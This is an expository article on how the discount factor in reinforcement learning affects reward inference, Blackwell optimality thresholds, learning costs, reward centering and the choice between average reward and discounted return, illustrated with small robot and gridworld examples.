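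The cancellation works for only one discount factor. If the demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and X is 10, it receives a reward of 9 on entering the state and a penalty of 10 one step later, which it discounts to 9. At γ = 0.8, the same penalty is discounted to 8, so each visit appears to bring a net gain of 1. If X were 1,000, the gain would be 100. As long as some policies visit the state more than others, a large enough positive or negative X can change which policy is optimal at 0.8. The demonstrator acts the same way with or without these rewards and penalties, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether they are part of its reward function.

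The problem also arises in reverse. Rewards that cancel out at a discount factor of 0.8 make no difference to an observer who assumes 0.8, but they can change which policy is optimal at 0.9. The guarantee therefore fails whichever of the two values the designer later uses with the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate found this result quite surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value was used to produce a policy.

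The theorem requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. The researchers expect the optimal policies to be similar if the two discount factors are nearly equal, but they leave this case to later work. The crawler fits that expectation, since an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.83 would infer a value of at least 1.02, much closer to the truth than 1.10.

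The theorem may also fail if the observer already knows a lot about the reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward that is nonzero for only one transition between states. The discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal, so using the wrong value does no harm.

### Short-sighted demonstrators in three gridworlds

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the assumed model of behaviour departs from the demonstrator's actual behaviour. It proves that even a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses an adversarial construction, though, which changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record.

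They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the difference between the assumed and the actual behaviour. If the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the demonstrator has γ₂, that difference is at most:

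2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose when both are near 1. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. The Kullback–Leibler divergence it limits would be only about 7 if the observer assigned a probability of 0.001 to an action the demonstrator always takes. For realistic discount factors, the experiments are therefore more informative than the bound.

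Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted demonstrators in three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. A distant goal was worth 3 and a nearer waypoint 1. An agent that entered the waypoint or a lava cell was stuck there, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The true discount factor was 0.98, which made the goal the better choice. The demonstrators had lower discount factors and so were more strongly drawn to the waypoint. The observer assumed a discount factor of 0.98 and had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

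A simpler calculation, without lava or wrong moves, shows the direction of the error. Suppose the waypoint is two steps away with a reward of 1, the goal is eight steps away with a reward of 3, and each reward is given once, on arrival. A demonstrator with a discount factor below 0.833 will go to the waypoint, because discounting over the extra six steps reduces the goal's value from 3 to less than 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would expect those steps to reduce the goal's value by only 11 per cent, and would conclude that the goal is worth at most 1.13. This observer undervalues the goal by assuming too high a discount factor, whereas the crawler's observer assumed one that was too low and overvalued a reward.

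In all three gridworlds, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the difference. Hong and colleagues plot these errors as curves but do not give numbers. Because the true value was 3 and the lowest candidate was 1, the observer could not undervalue the goal by more than 2.

These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the observer had only one number to infer. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that the theorem's proof depends on. The experiments therefore support the view that a small discount error does little damage when the observer already knows most of the reward. They provide less evidence about an observer who has to infer the whole reward.

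A small error in the reward does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward itself because some environments amplify small errors, as the worn crawler does on a small scale.

### Can behaviour reveal both the reward and the discount factor?

An observer could try to avoid the problem by inferring the discount factor along with the reward. Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice face the same task when they estimate people's preferences from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust describe dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning as two approaches to the same problem.

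An observer can't identify both the reward and the discount factor from behaviour alone. For example, a reward of 1 for every action the crawling robot's policy chooses and 0 for any other action would make its three-step gait optimal at every discount factor. The observer could rule out this reward only by already knowing something about the robot's reward.

The same is true if the demonstrator chooses with some randomness. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit such a demonstrator in a task of fixed length. Leaving out the time index, it is:

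reward for action a in state s = log π(a|s) − γ × (expected v in the next state) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and v can be any function of the state that is zero when the task ends. If we set v to zero everywhere, γ disappears from the formula, and the reward log π(a|s) explains the behaviour perfectly at every discount factor.

Economists reached a similar conclusion much earlier. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces it to work by Rust in 1994 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, who showed that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs.

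One common way to narrow down the reward is to fix the reward of one action in every state. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that it may be reasonable to give an outside option an immediate reward of zero. This leaves one reward function for each discount factor but doesn't determine the discount factor, because in the formula above we can choose v to make the fixed action's reward zero for any γ.

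To learn the discount factor, the observer needs to compare two situations in which an action has the same immediate payoff but different future consequences. If the demonstrator chooses differently in them, the difference reflects how heavily it weighs future payoffs. Economists call the assumption of equal immediate payoffs an exclusion restriction.

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that each restriction of this kind gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. The equation can have several solutions, though only finitely many, so one restriction may not be enough to identify the discount factor. Modelling people who give extra weight to the present takes two discount factors, one for the step from now to later and another for each further delay. Identifying both takes at least two exclusion restrictions,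 according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). *Semiparametric Identification* instead uses restrictions on the shape of the payoff function.

The problem is easier if the observer already knows the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a method for inferring the demonstrator's discounting in this case, even when it doesn't follow the usual powers of γ. For an observer who knows that every pull of the crawler's arm is worth 1, the three-step gait implies a discount factor of at least 0.838. If the arm had room for a four-step stroke and the crawler still used three steps, the discount factor would be between 0.838 and 0.902. The gait can't narrow this range further, because the crawler behaves the same way at every discount factor within it.

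Demonstrators who have the same reward but different discount factors are another source of information. Yao and colleagues studied this case for demonstrators who choose with some randomness. Each additional demonstrator adds an equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. With enough demonstrators, wrong discount factors should therefore lead to equations that no single reward can satisfy.

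They tested this in three small simulated tasks, trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three demonstrators, a reward could explain everyone's behaviour only under the true discount factors. With two demonstrators in the simplest task, some reward could explain both demonstrators' behaviour under every pair of discount factors they tried, and about 40 per cent of those rewards did not transfer well to new tasks.

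This check assumed that the observer knew each demonstrator's exact policy. Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that estimate the reward and the discount factors together. In the simplest task, one algorithm estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 for the three demonstrators. The order from least to most patient was correct, but the values did not match the true ones.

The method also depends on the demonstrators having the same reward. If their rewards could differ, the observer could again explain each demonstrator's behaviour separately at any discount factor.

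## How high the discount factor must be, and what raising it costs

A discount factor misleads a designer or an observer when it lies on the wrong side of a threshold that depends on the task. The threshold was about 0.838 for Ertel's crawler, 0.803 for the delivery robot and 0.916 for the robot on the line. In any finite task, setting γ high enough avoids the problem, but designers rarely know how high is enough, and high values make learning slower and noisier.

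### Why average reward wins as γ approaches 1

Blackwell showed in 1962 that a policy's discounted return has three parts. Dewanto and Gallagher write them as:

discounted return = (average reward) / (1−γ) + start-up term + remainder

The start-up term, known as the bias, is roughly the total reward that a policy gains or loses because it does not earn its average from the first step. It does not depend on γ, and the remainder shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

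For the crawler starting in the top left corner, the start-up term works out at −1.3125 for the three-step gait and −1 for the two-step gait. Both are negative because the arm has to travel before its first pull. The average rewards are 3/8 and 1/3, which differ by 1/24, so the three-step gait leads by

(1/24) / (1−γ) − 0.3125 + remainder

| Discount factor | Lead from average reward | Start-up loss | Remainder | Total lead |
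|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.208 | −0.3125 | 0.073 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | −0.3125 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 4.167 | −0.3125 | 0.002 | 3.86 |

As γ approaches 1, the advantage from a higher average reward grows without limit, while the start-up loss stays the same. So when γ is high enough, the policy with the higher average reward has the higher discounted return, however slowly it starts.

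The formula also gives a rough estimate of the threshold. If we ignore the remainder, the two gaits tie when the effective horizon equals the start-up loss divided by the advantage in average reward. For the crawler this is 0.3125 ÷ (1/24), or 7.5 steps, compared with an exact value of 6.2. The required horizon is long when the better policy loses a lot of reward at the start or is only slightly better on average.

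If two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher start-up term ranks higher when γ is close enough to 1. The vacuum cleaner that stands idle for its first week has a lower start-up term than one that works from the first day, so it ranks lower. Policies can also have the same start-up term. For example, one policy might earn 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 immediately, 1 a step later and nothing after that. Their discounted returns are 2 and 1 + γ, which differ only in the remainder.

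### Policies that stay optimal

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. It also has the highest average reward and is best under all of these tie-breaks. Every task with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof in two steps.

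The discounted return of any fixed policy from a state is the reward there plus γ times the expected return from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives each return as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the crawler's formulas. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values.

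Second, a finite task has finitely many states and fixed policies, so the ranking of any two policies can change at only finitely many values of γ below 1. Between the highest of these values and 1, no ranking changes, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in that range is optimal at all of them.

The proof depends on the task being finite. Each step added to the crawler's stroke raises the threshold, from 0.838 to 0.902 to 0.934 and on towards 1. If the arm had unlimited reach, some longer stroke would always become better than the current one as γ rose, so no stroke would be Blackwell-optimal.

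Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. They give an example to show that this can be higher than the value from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The agent makes one choice among three options, collects the rewards that follow and then earns nothing more:

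| Discount factor | Option A: 1 now | Option B: 6 after one step, −8 after two | Option C: 8/3 after one step, −16/9 after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

Option A is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But option C ties with it at γ = 0.75, so an algorithm may return C there. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, not 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference between a Blackwell-optimal choice being optimal and being the only optimal choice.

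The same example shows that raising γ can make behaviour worse. Option A is also optimal below 0.25, so an agent with γ = 0.2 chooses correctly and one with γ = 0.4 does not. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that which of two policies is better can change any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. Even if raising γ from 0.95 to 0.97 does not change an agent's behaviour, raising it to 0.99 might.

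### Why designers rarely know the threshold

The threshold depends on the rewards and on how actions change the state, and a learning agent knows neither at the start. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the threshold is difficult to determine even when both are known. Finding it exactly requires working out which policies are best at different discount factors, and that work already identifies the desired policy.

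Dewanto and Gallagher measured thresholds in several small tasks. In GridNav-25, an agent crosses a grid without obstacles, earning +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. The task repeats because the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal. They ran Q-learning with different discount factors, compared the average rewards, and found a threshold of about 0.83. Discount factors below the threshold led to worse policies, while higher ones slowed learning. With values near the threshold, Q-learning achieved the best average reward, or close to it, sooner than with values near 1.

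Some of the poor results below γ = 0.83 may come from the difficulty of learning rather than from how discounting ranks the policies. If the agent never slipped, the shortest route would be optimal even at a low γ. But at γ = 0.8, a reward 40 steps away has only about 0.01 per cent of its undiscounted value, so Q-learning has to detect tiny differences between actions far from the goal.

Dewanto and Gallagher also varied the number of states in a queueing task and in a chain of states, and a constant in the reward of a third task. The threshold changed each time, following no simple rule.

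Another experiment mapped how a policy's score changes with two adjustable parameters. When γ was near the threshold, the map of discounted return already resembled the map of average reward. When γ was far below it, the policy with the best average reward sat on a lower, local peak of the discounted return, so an algorithm that found the highest peak would do worse by the designer's standard than one that got stuck on the local one.

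### Values of γ that are certainly high enough

A designer who doesn't know the threshold might use a discount factor known to be above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived the first such value that requires no assumption about how the states are connected. Two policies perform equally well when a certain polynomial in γ equals zero, and this polynomial also equals zero at γ = 1. A theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between different zeros of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so the threshold must be at least that far below 1. The distance depends only on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities.

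Later papers have improved the result enormously. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, used theorems that separate a zero from 1 in particular, instead of separating any two zeros. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, showed that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. We can insert the numbers for Ertel's grid, which has 16 states, rewards between −1 and 1 and no randomness:

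| Bound | Effective horizon that is certainly long enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10³⁷² steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | about 14 billion steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 97,000 steps |

Even the best of these bounds is more than ten thousand times the 6.2 steps at which the three-step gait overtakes the two-step gait. The bounds are so high because they must hold for the worst task of a given size, and some small tasks need a very high γ.

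Allamigeon and colleagues construct one. In a version with five states, the agent can wait in the first state for a reward of 0, or make an attempt for a reward of −1. An attempt succeeds if four moves in a row succeed, each with a probability of one in ten, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Success leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying loses about 10,000 on average before it succeeds, then earns more than that over the rest of an endless run. The threshold for the discount factor is about 0.9999, an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Each extra state in the chain multiplies the horizon by ten. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) also notes that a few states can make the Blackwell discount factor of a whole task very high.

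A designer who can accept a slightly worse policy can use a much shorter effective horizon. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result for tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If this takes at most H steps on average and the designer accepts a loss of ε in average reward, an effective horizon of the order of H/ε is enough. With H = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01 per step, that is of the order of 1,000 steps, regardless of the threshold for an exactly optimal policy.

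*Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (Kakade, 2001) gave an earlier guarantee of this kind. Its bound on the average reward of a policy learned with discounting depends on how γ compares with the task's mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's starting state has almost no influence on where it is. This comparison matters because γ determines how much weight the discounted return gives to the steps before that point. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's mixing time is 50 minutes. At γ = 0.999, the first 50 minutes carry only 5 per cent of the weight, so the discounted return mostly reflects long-run behaviour, whereas at γ = 0.9 they carry more than 99 per cent.

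### The error from a discount factor that is too low

Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer proved in 2008 a limit on the error that a low discount factor can cause. As Dewanto and Gallagher report it, the highest discounted return at γ differs from the highest discounted return at the Blackwell discount factor γ_B by at most

(γ_B − γ) × (largest reward) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ_B))

If the largest reward is 1 and γ_B is 0.99, the limit is 90 for γ = 0.9, 80 for γ = 0.95 and 50 for γ = 0.98. The fraction equals 1/(1 − γ_B) − 1/(1 − γ), the difference between the two effective horizons. For γ = 0.9, that is 100 − 10.

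The limit can greatly overstate the performance lost by using a low discount factor. An agent that earns 1 at every step, whatever it does, has a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The error is 90, although all policies are equally good and the lower discount factor loses no performance. The formula mostly reflects how the scale of the return changes with γ. Nan Jiang and colleagues tightened the limit in 2016 by taking the task's rewards and transitions into account. They also emphasised that the error does not always fall as γ rises, which is consistent with Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples of policies that repeatedly change rank as γ changes.

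### What a high discount factor costs

Raising γ can increase the computation or experience an algorithm needs, so the designer can't simply choose 0.99999 and ignore the threshold. Gaubert and colleagues summarise the best guarantees for standard algorithms. If a program knows the task's rewards and transitions, the number of iterations grows in proportion to the effective horizon, as with the sweeps of value iteration. If it has to learn them from experience, the amount of experience grows with the cube of the horizon. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer, so the experience needed for the guarantee rises about a thousandfold. Actual runs may need much less. Dewanto and Gallagher also mention a variant of Q-learning for which the amount of experience needed does not depend on γ, though only for a specific type of task.

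Raising the discount factor also makes returns noisier. Suppose each of the delivery robot's rewards has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the discounted return of a single run then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. Between 0.99 and 0.999, the advantage of going straight to the mailroom grows only from 4.6 to 5.0, so the robot would need about eight times as many runs at 0.999 to detect it equally reliably.

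Single-precision arithmetic, which many neural networks use, rounds a γ of 0.99999999 to 1, and the discounted sum may then no longer be finite. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that when γ is very close to 1, average reward dominates the computed values so strongly that rounding can hide the smaller terms that break ties. The vacuum cleaner that idles for a week might then look as good as the one that starts at once. They conclude that γ has a practical upper limit as well as a lower one, and that the upper limit depends on the program.

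### When a shorter horizon gives better behaviour

A low discount factor can also improve long-run behaviour if the agent has little data. Suppose that a delivery robot earns 1 per step on its present route and can transfer permanently to another building. The transfer takes one step and earns nothing. In the new building, the robot will earn 3 per step if the building is busy and 0 if it is quiet. The robot knows only the proportion p of five earlier transfers that led to a busy building, and it transfers when 3pγ is greater than 1.

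With γ = 0.99, two busy buildings out of five are enough to make it transfer. With γ = 0.8, it needs three. The table gives the probability that the robot transfers, depending on the true chance of a busy building:

| True chance of a busy building | Expected reward per step after transferring | Transfers at γ = 0.99 | Transfers at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.6 | 26 per cent | 6 per cent |
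| 40 per cent | 1.2 | 66 per cent | 32 per cent |

If the true chance is 20 per cent, the robot should stay, and the lower discount factor protects it from acting on a lucky sample. If the true chance is 40 per cent, the robot should transfer, but the lower discount factor usually prevents this. With enough data, γ = 0.99 would lead to the right choice in both cases, while γ = 0.8 would still keep the robot from transferring when the chance is 40 per cent.

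*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts a 2015 study of this trade-off in agents that estimate a model of the task from data and then plan with it. In that study, Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance such an agent can lose by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to judge it. The limit depends on the number of samples used to estimate the model and the number of policies that could be optimal under some model. At γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so an agent that knows them will choose the same actions whatever its model predicts. As γ rises, more policies can look best under one faulty model or another, so there are more ways for a model error to lead the planner to a bad policy. In their experiments, intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

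*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot planner that predicts the future with a learned neural network. The experiment varied how many steps the planner looked ahead without changing the network. Looking between 6 and 14 steps ahead worked best on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the planner's usual setting, because prediction errors accumulate. The experiment limited the planning horizon directly instead of lowering γ, but the reason for looking less far ahead is the same.

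A designer can use a low γ in this way without changing the goal by keeping two discount factors separate. *POMRL* (2022) defines good performance with an evaluation discount factor and plans with another, chosen to lose as little as possible by the evaluation standard. In its experiments, the best planning value rose when the agent had more samples or better prior knowledge of the task. The crawler's single discount factor also defines what counts as good, so more data would not change its choice of gait at γ = 0.8. A designer can therefore ask whether a low γ would still be the best choice with unlimited data. It would not be if the goal is average reward and the low γ ranks a worse policy first.

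A short horizon is also a particular disadvantage when the agent must gather information before it can act well. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information as well as reward with one that plans for reward alone. Two of the tasks, diagnosis and choosing between uncertain options, required several observations to find out the true situation. On these tasks, the two agents did equally well at γ = 0.9 and 0.95, but at 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on diagnosis and 22 points higher on the choice task. On a third task, a single type of observation was enough, and both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every discount factor.

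### Reward centering

Some of the costs of a high γ come from the size of the numbers, which designers can reduce without shortening the horizon. The largest part of the discounted return is average reward divided by 1−γ, and in most repeating tasks it is the same for every state. It therefore tells the agent nothing about which action to take, but a neural network still has to learn it. Reward centering, the subtraction of average reward that Naik recommends, removes this term, as *Reward Centering* (2024) explains. For the three-step gait, starting from the top left corner, the effect is:

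| Discount factor | Discounted return | With centred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.53 | −1.22 |
| 0.99 | 36.20 | −1.30 |
| 0.999 | 373.69 | −1.31 |

The centred values approach the start-up term of −1.3125 and barely change as γ rises. A designer could therefore raise γ during training without forcing the program to relearn all its values on a new scale.

The simplest way to estimate the average is to keep a running mean of the rewards the agent receives. This mean describes the policy collecting the data, which may not be the policy the agent is learning. A more elaborate method adjusts the estimate using the agent's prediction errors and also works with data from other policies. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested this method with several deep-learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games adapted to run without an end. It found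 that centering helped when γ was large and removed the harm done by adding a large constant to every reward. At γ = 0.99, adding 100 to each reward raises every value by 10,000.

Centering does not make rewards less random, so an agent with a long horizon still has to distinguish small advantages from accumulated noise. It also does not help the designer decide how high γ should be. *On shallow planning under partial observability* suggests programs that choose the discount factor automatically or use a different one in each state, so that a few difficult states would not require a long horizon for the whole task.

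## Average reward as the objective, and when discounting belongs in it

A designer who raises the discount factor or centres the rewards still uses discounted return as a stand-in for average reward. In 2019, Naik and colleagues argued that designers of continuing tasks should maximise average reward directly. They claimed that discounted reinforcement learning, in its usual formulation, is not an optimisation problem, which is a stronger objection than that a low γ can select the wrong policy.

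### Policies that discounting cannot rank

An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that scores each one. Here the candidates are policies, but the usual definition of a discounted optimum does not give each policy a single score. Under that definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This comparison gives only a partial order, because it doesn't rank two policies when each does better than the other from some states.

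The gaps cause no problem when the agent can store a separate action for every state, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in all states at once. In large tasks, however, the agent uses a neural network or another approximation that can't represent every policy, and it may not be able to represent the one that is best everywhere. Naik and colleagues argue that, among the remaining policies, there is usually no single one that beats the others in every state.

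For example, suppose a vacuum cleaner alternates between a carpeted hall and a tiled kitchen, spending one step in each, but can't tell which room it is in. It therefore has to use the same setting in both. The brush picks up 1 gram in the hall and nothing in the kitchen, while suction picks up nothing in the hall and 1.1 grams in the kitchen. At γ = 0.8, the returns are:

| Policy | Discounted return from the hall | Discounted return from the kitchen | Average reward |
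|---|---|---|---|
| Always brush | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| Always suction | 2.44 | 3.06 | 0.55 |
| Brush in the hall, suction in the kitchen | 5.22 | 5.28 | 1.05 |

The third policy is best from both rooms, but this machine can't follow it. Of the other two policies, using the brush is better from the hall and using suction is better from the kitchen. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because using the brush more often always raises the return from the hall and lowers the return from the kitchen. The machine therefore has no best policy under the usual definition.

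Average reward gives each policy a single score, and suction scores highest. Naik and colleagues conclude that average reward guarantees an optimal policy among those the agent can represent. This is slightly too strong, because policies can all be ranked without any of them being the best. If a network always gives both settings a probability above zero, it can choose suction 99.9 per cent of the time but not 100 per cent, so a slightly better policy always exists. This matters little in practice because the network can get as close to the best score as the designer likes.

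### Why discounted returns average out to average reward

Discounted return and average reward can rank policies differently, but an exact identity connects them. Let g be a policy's average reward, and let V be its discounted return averaged over states, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there. Then V = g/(1 − γ). Dewanto and Gallagher derive this from the fact that the return from any state equals the reward there plus γ times the expected return from the next state.

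We can average both sides of that equation over the states. The rewards average to g. If we pick the current state according to the long-run shares of time, the next state follows the same shares, so the returns from the next state also average to V. This gives:

V = g + γV

V = g / (1−γ)

For the vacuum cleaner with suction, the average of 2.44 and 3.06 is 2.75, or 0.55/0.2. For the brush, the average is 2.5, or 0.5/0.2.

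The identity holds for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so ranking policies by V gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. Naik and colleagues add that it also holds, with a different constant, for other ways of discounting, as long as the weights don't depend on the state and have a finite sum. It fails for hyperbolic discounting because weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have an infinite sum.

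γ affects what Q-learning learns, but it would have no effect on an algorithm that maximised V. Q-learning chooses the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, without accounting for how the choice changes the time spent in other states. That is why it goes left in the two-choice task at γ = 0.8, although doing so halves V.

The vacuum cleaner's setting doesn't affect where the machine goes, so the share of time it spends in each room is fixed. A policy-gradient update without the factor γᵗ weights both rooms equally, so suction's 1.1 grams outweigh the brush's 1 gram, and the machine learns to use suction at any γ. If the update includes γᵗ and the machine starts in the hall, the kitchen gets only 0.8 times the hall's weight. Suction's 1.1 grams then count as 0.88, and the machine learns to use the brush. The mathematically correct discounted update therefore leads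 to the lower average reward here.

### Judging policies from a fixed start

Mathematically, discounting gives a complete ranking of policies once the designer specifies where the agent starts, because each policy then has a single score, its expected discounted return from the start. Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods this way. The claim that discounting is not an optimisation problem therefore applies only to the definition that compares policies in every state.

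Naik and colleagues consider this reply and object that the resulting objective is a poor one for a continuing task. The agent may never return to its starting states, yet the objective depends mainly on the rewards it collects soon after leaving them. At γ = 0.8, the brush has the higher score if the probability that the vacuum cleaner starts in the hall is above about 71 per cent. The machine would then collect 9 per cent less dust than it could for as long as it runs, because of how likely it was to start in the hall.

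The designer could instead weight the states by importance. Naik and colleagues accept that this may be useful in some applications, but point out that somebody has to supply the weights, as with the rewards. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them needs no extra information, but by the identity above it ranks policies the same way as average reward.

Their objection to a fixed start holds only if the discounting is artificial. If a robot really has an expected life of five steps, the steps soon after the start make up most of its life, so it makes sense for them to dominate the score.

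### What average reward leaves out

A finite loss, however large, does not change the long-run average reward. That is harmless for the vacuum cleaner that stands idle for its first week, but it means the objective also gives no weight to serious damage that can happen only once.

Suppose that a delivery robot earns 2 per step and can use a corridor that contains a glass case. At every step there, it has a 1 per cent chance of smashing the case, which subtracts 500 from its reward. Afterwards it carries on as before. If it keeps using the corridor forever, it is certain to smash the case, but its average reward remains 2 because the loss happens only once. At γ = 0.99, the accident lowers the expected discounted return by about 251, so a robot that maximises discounted return has a strong reason to stay out.

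If the corridor is also a short cut that raises earnings to 2.01 per step, average reward favours using it, even though the extra earnings take 50,000 steps to make up for the glass. That may be acceptable for a machine that runs for years, but one that its owner will replace after 10,000 steps loses more than it gains.

Average reward is also uninformative in tasks that end. Researchers often model the end as a final state in which the agent earns 0 forever. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, every policy that is sure to reach this state then has an average reward of zero, however well it did on the way. Suppose a courier robot has one parcel to deliver and can take three routes:

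| Route | Rewards | Average reward | Total reward | Discounted return at γ = 0.8 | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express, with a fee | 9 at once | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Short | 10 after one step | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Long | 10 after two steps | 0 | 10 | 6.4 | 9.8 |

All three routes have the same average reward. Total reward is lower for the express route and equal for the other two, although most people would prefer the parcel to arrive sooner.

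### Criteria that break the ties

Arthur Veinott proposed a series of stricter criteria in 1969, which Dewanto and Gallagher recommend as a basis for reinforcement learning without a discount factor. Each has a number n, starting at −1. A policy meets criterion n if, compared with every other policy and from every state,

the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (its discounted return − the other policy's) / (1−γ)ⁿ

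is at least zero.

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1−γ, and the limit is the difference in average reward. With n = 0, it also compares the start-up terms of policies with equal averages. In a task that ends, this means comparing total rewards. The short route beats the express one when n = 0, because 10γ − 9 approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

The short and long routes differ by 10γ − 10γ² = 10γ(1−γ), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. At n = 1, the formula divides this difference by 1−γ, leaving 10γ, which approaches 10, so the short route is better. Dividing by a higher power of 1−γ reveals differences that would otherwise vanish in the limit.

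The second criterion, n = 0, also handles the first version of the glass case. Using the corridor leaves the average at 2 but lowers the start-up term by 500, so the robot should stay out. The criterion doesn't help when the corridor is a short cut, because each criterion only breaks ties left by the one before, so any gain in average reward outweighs any finite amount of damage.

In a finite task, a policy that meets enough of these criteria is also Blackwell-optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each criterion builds on quantities from the earlier ones. Average-reward algorithms already estimate the first two quantities, the average reward and the start-up term, so they are a natural starting point for methods that target later criteria.

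For tasks that end, we can also send the agent back to the start each time it finishes and maximise the average reward over many rounds. Dewanto and Gallagher tried this on two tasks. An average-reward version of Q-learning reached the same final performance as a version that maximised total reward, and reached it faster. They take this as a sign that both ways of modelling the task have the same optimal policy.

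The courier's routes show that this is not true in general. If returning to the start takes one step, the express route earns 9 every two steps, or 4.5 per step. The short route earns 10 every three steps, or 3.33 per step, and the long route earns 2.5 per step. The express route is therefore best when more parcels are always waiting, even though the short route is best for a single parcel.

### Average reward in deep learning

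Simulated robots show a similar difference between one attempt and many. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* trained discounted algorithms on two versions of the same walking tasks. In one version, only rewards before a fall counted. In the other, a fall subtracted 10 from the reward, and the robot then continued from a fresh start. The researchers evaluated the policies learned in both versions by their reward per step in the continuing version.

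In most cases, robots trained on the continuing version received more reward per step but fell more often. With SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the simulated humanoid averaged a reward of 8.0 per step instead of 6.2, but needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps instead of one or two. It had learned to move aggressively because this gained more reward than it lost by falling.

A larger penalty for falling changed this behaviour. Raising the reset penalty from 1 to 100 cut the humanoid's resets from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, and its reward per step, excluding the penalties, hardly changed. A designer who doesn't want a robot to fall therefore has to penalise falling in the reward, which in this case barely slowed the robot.

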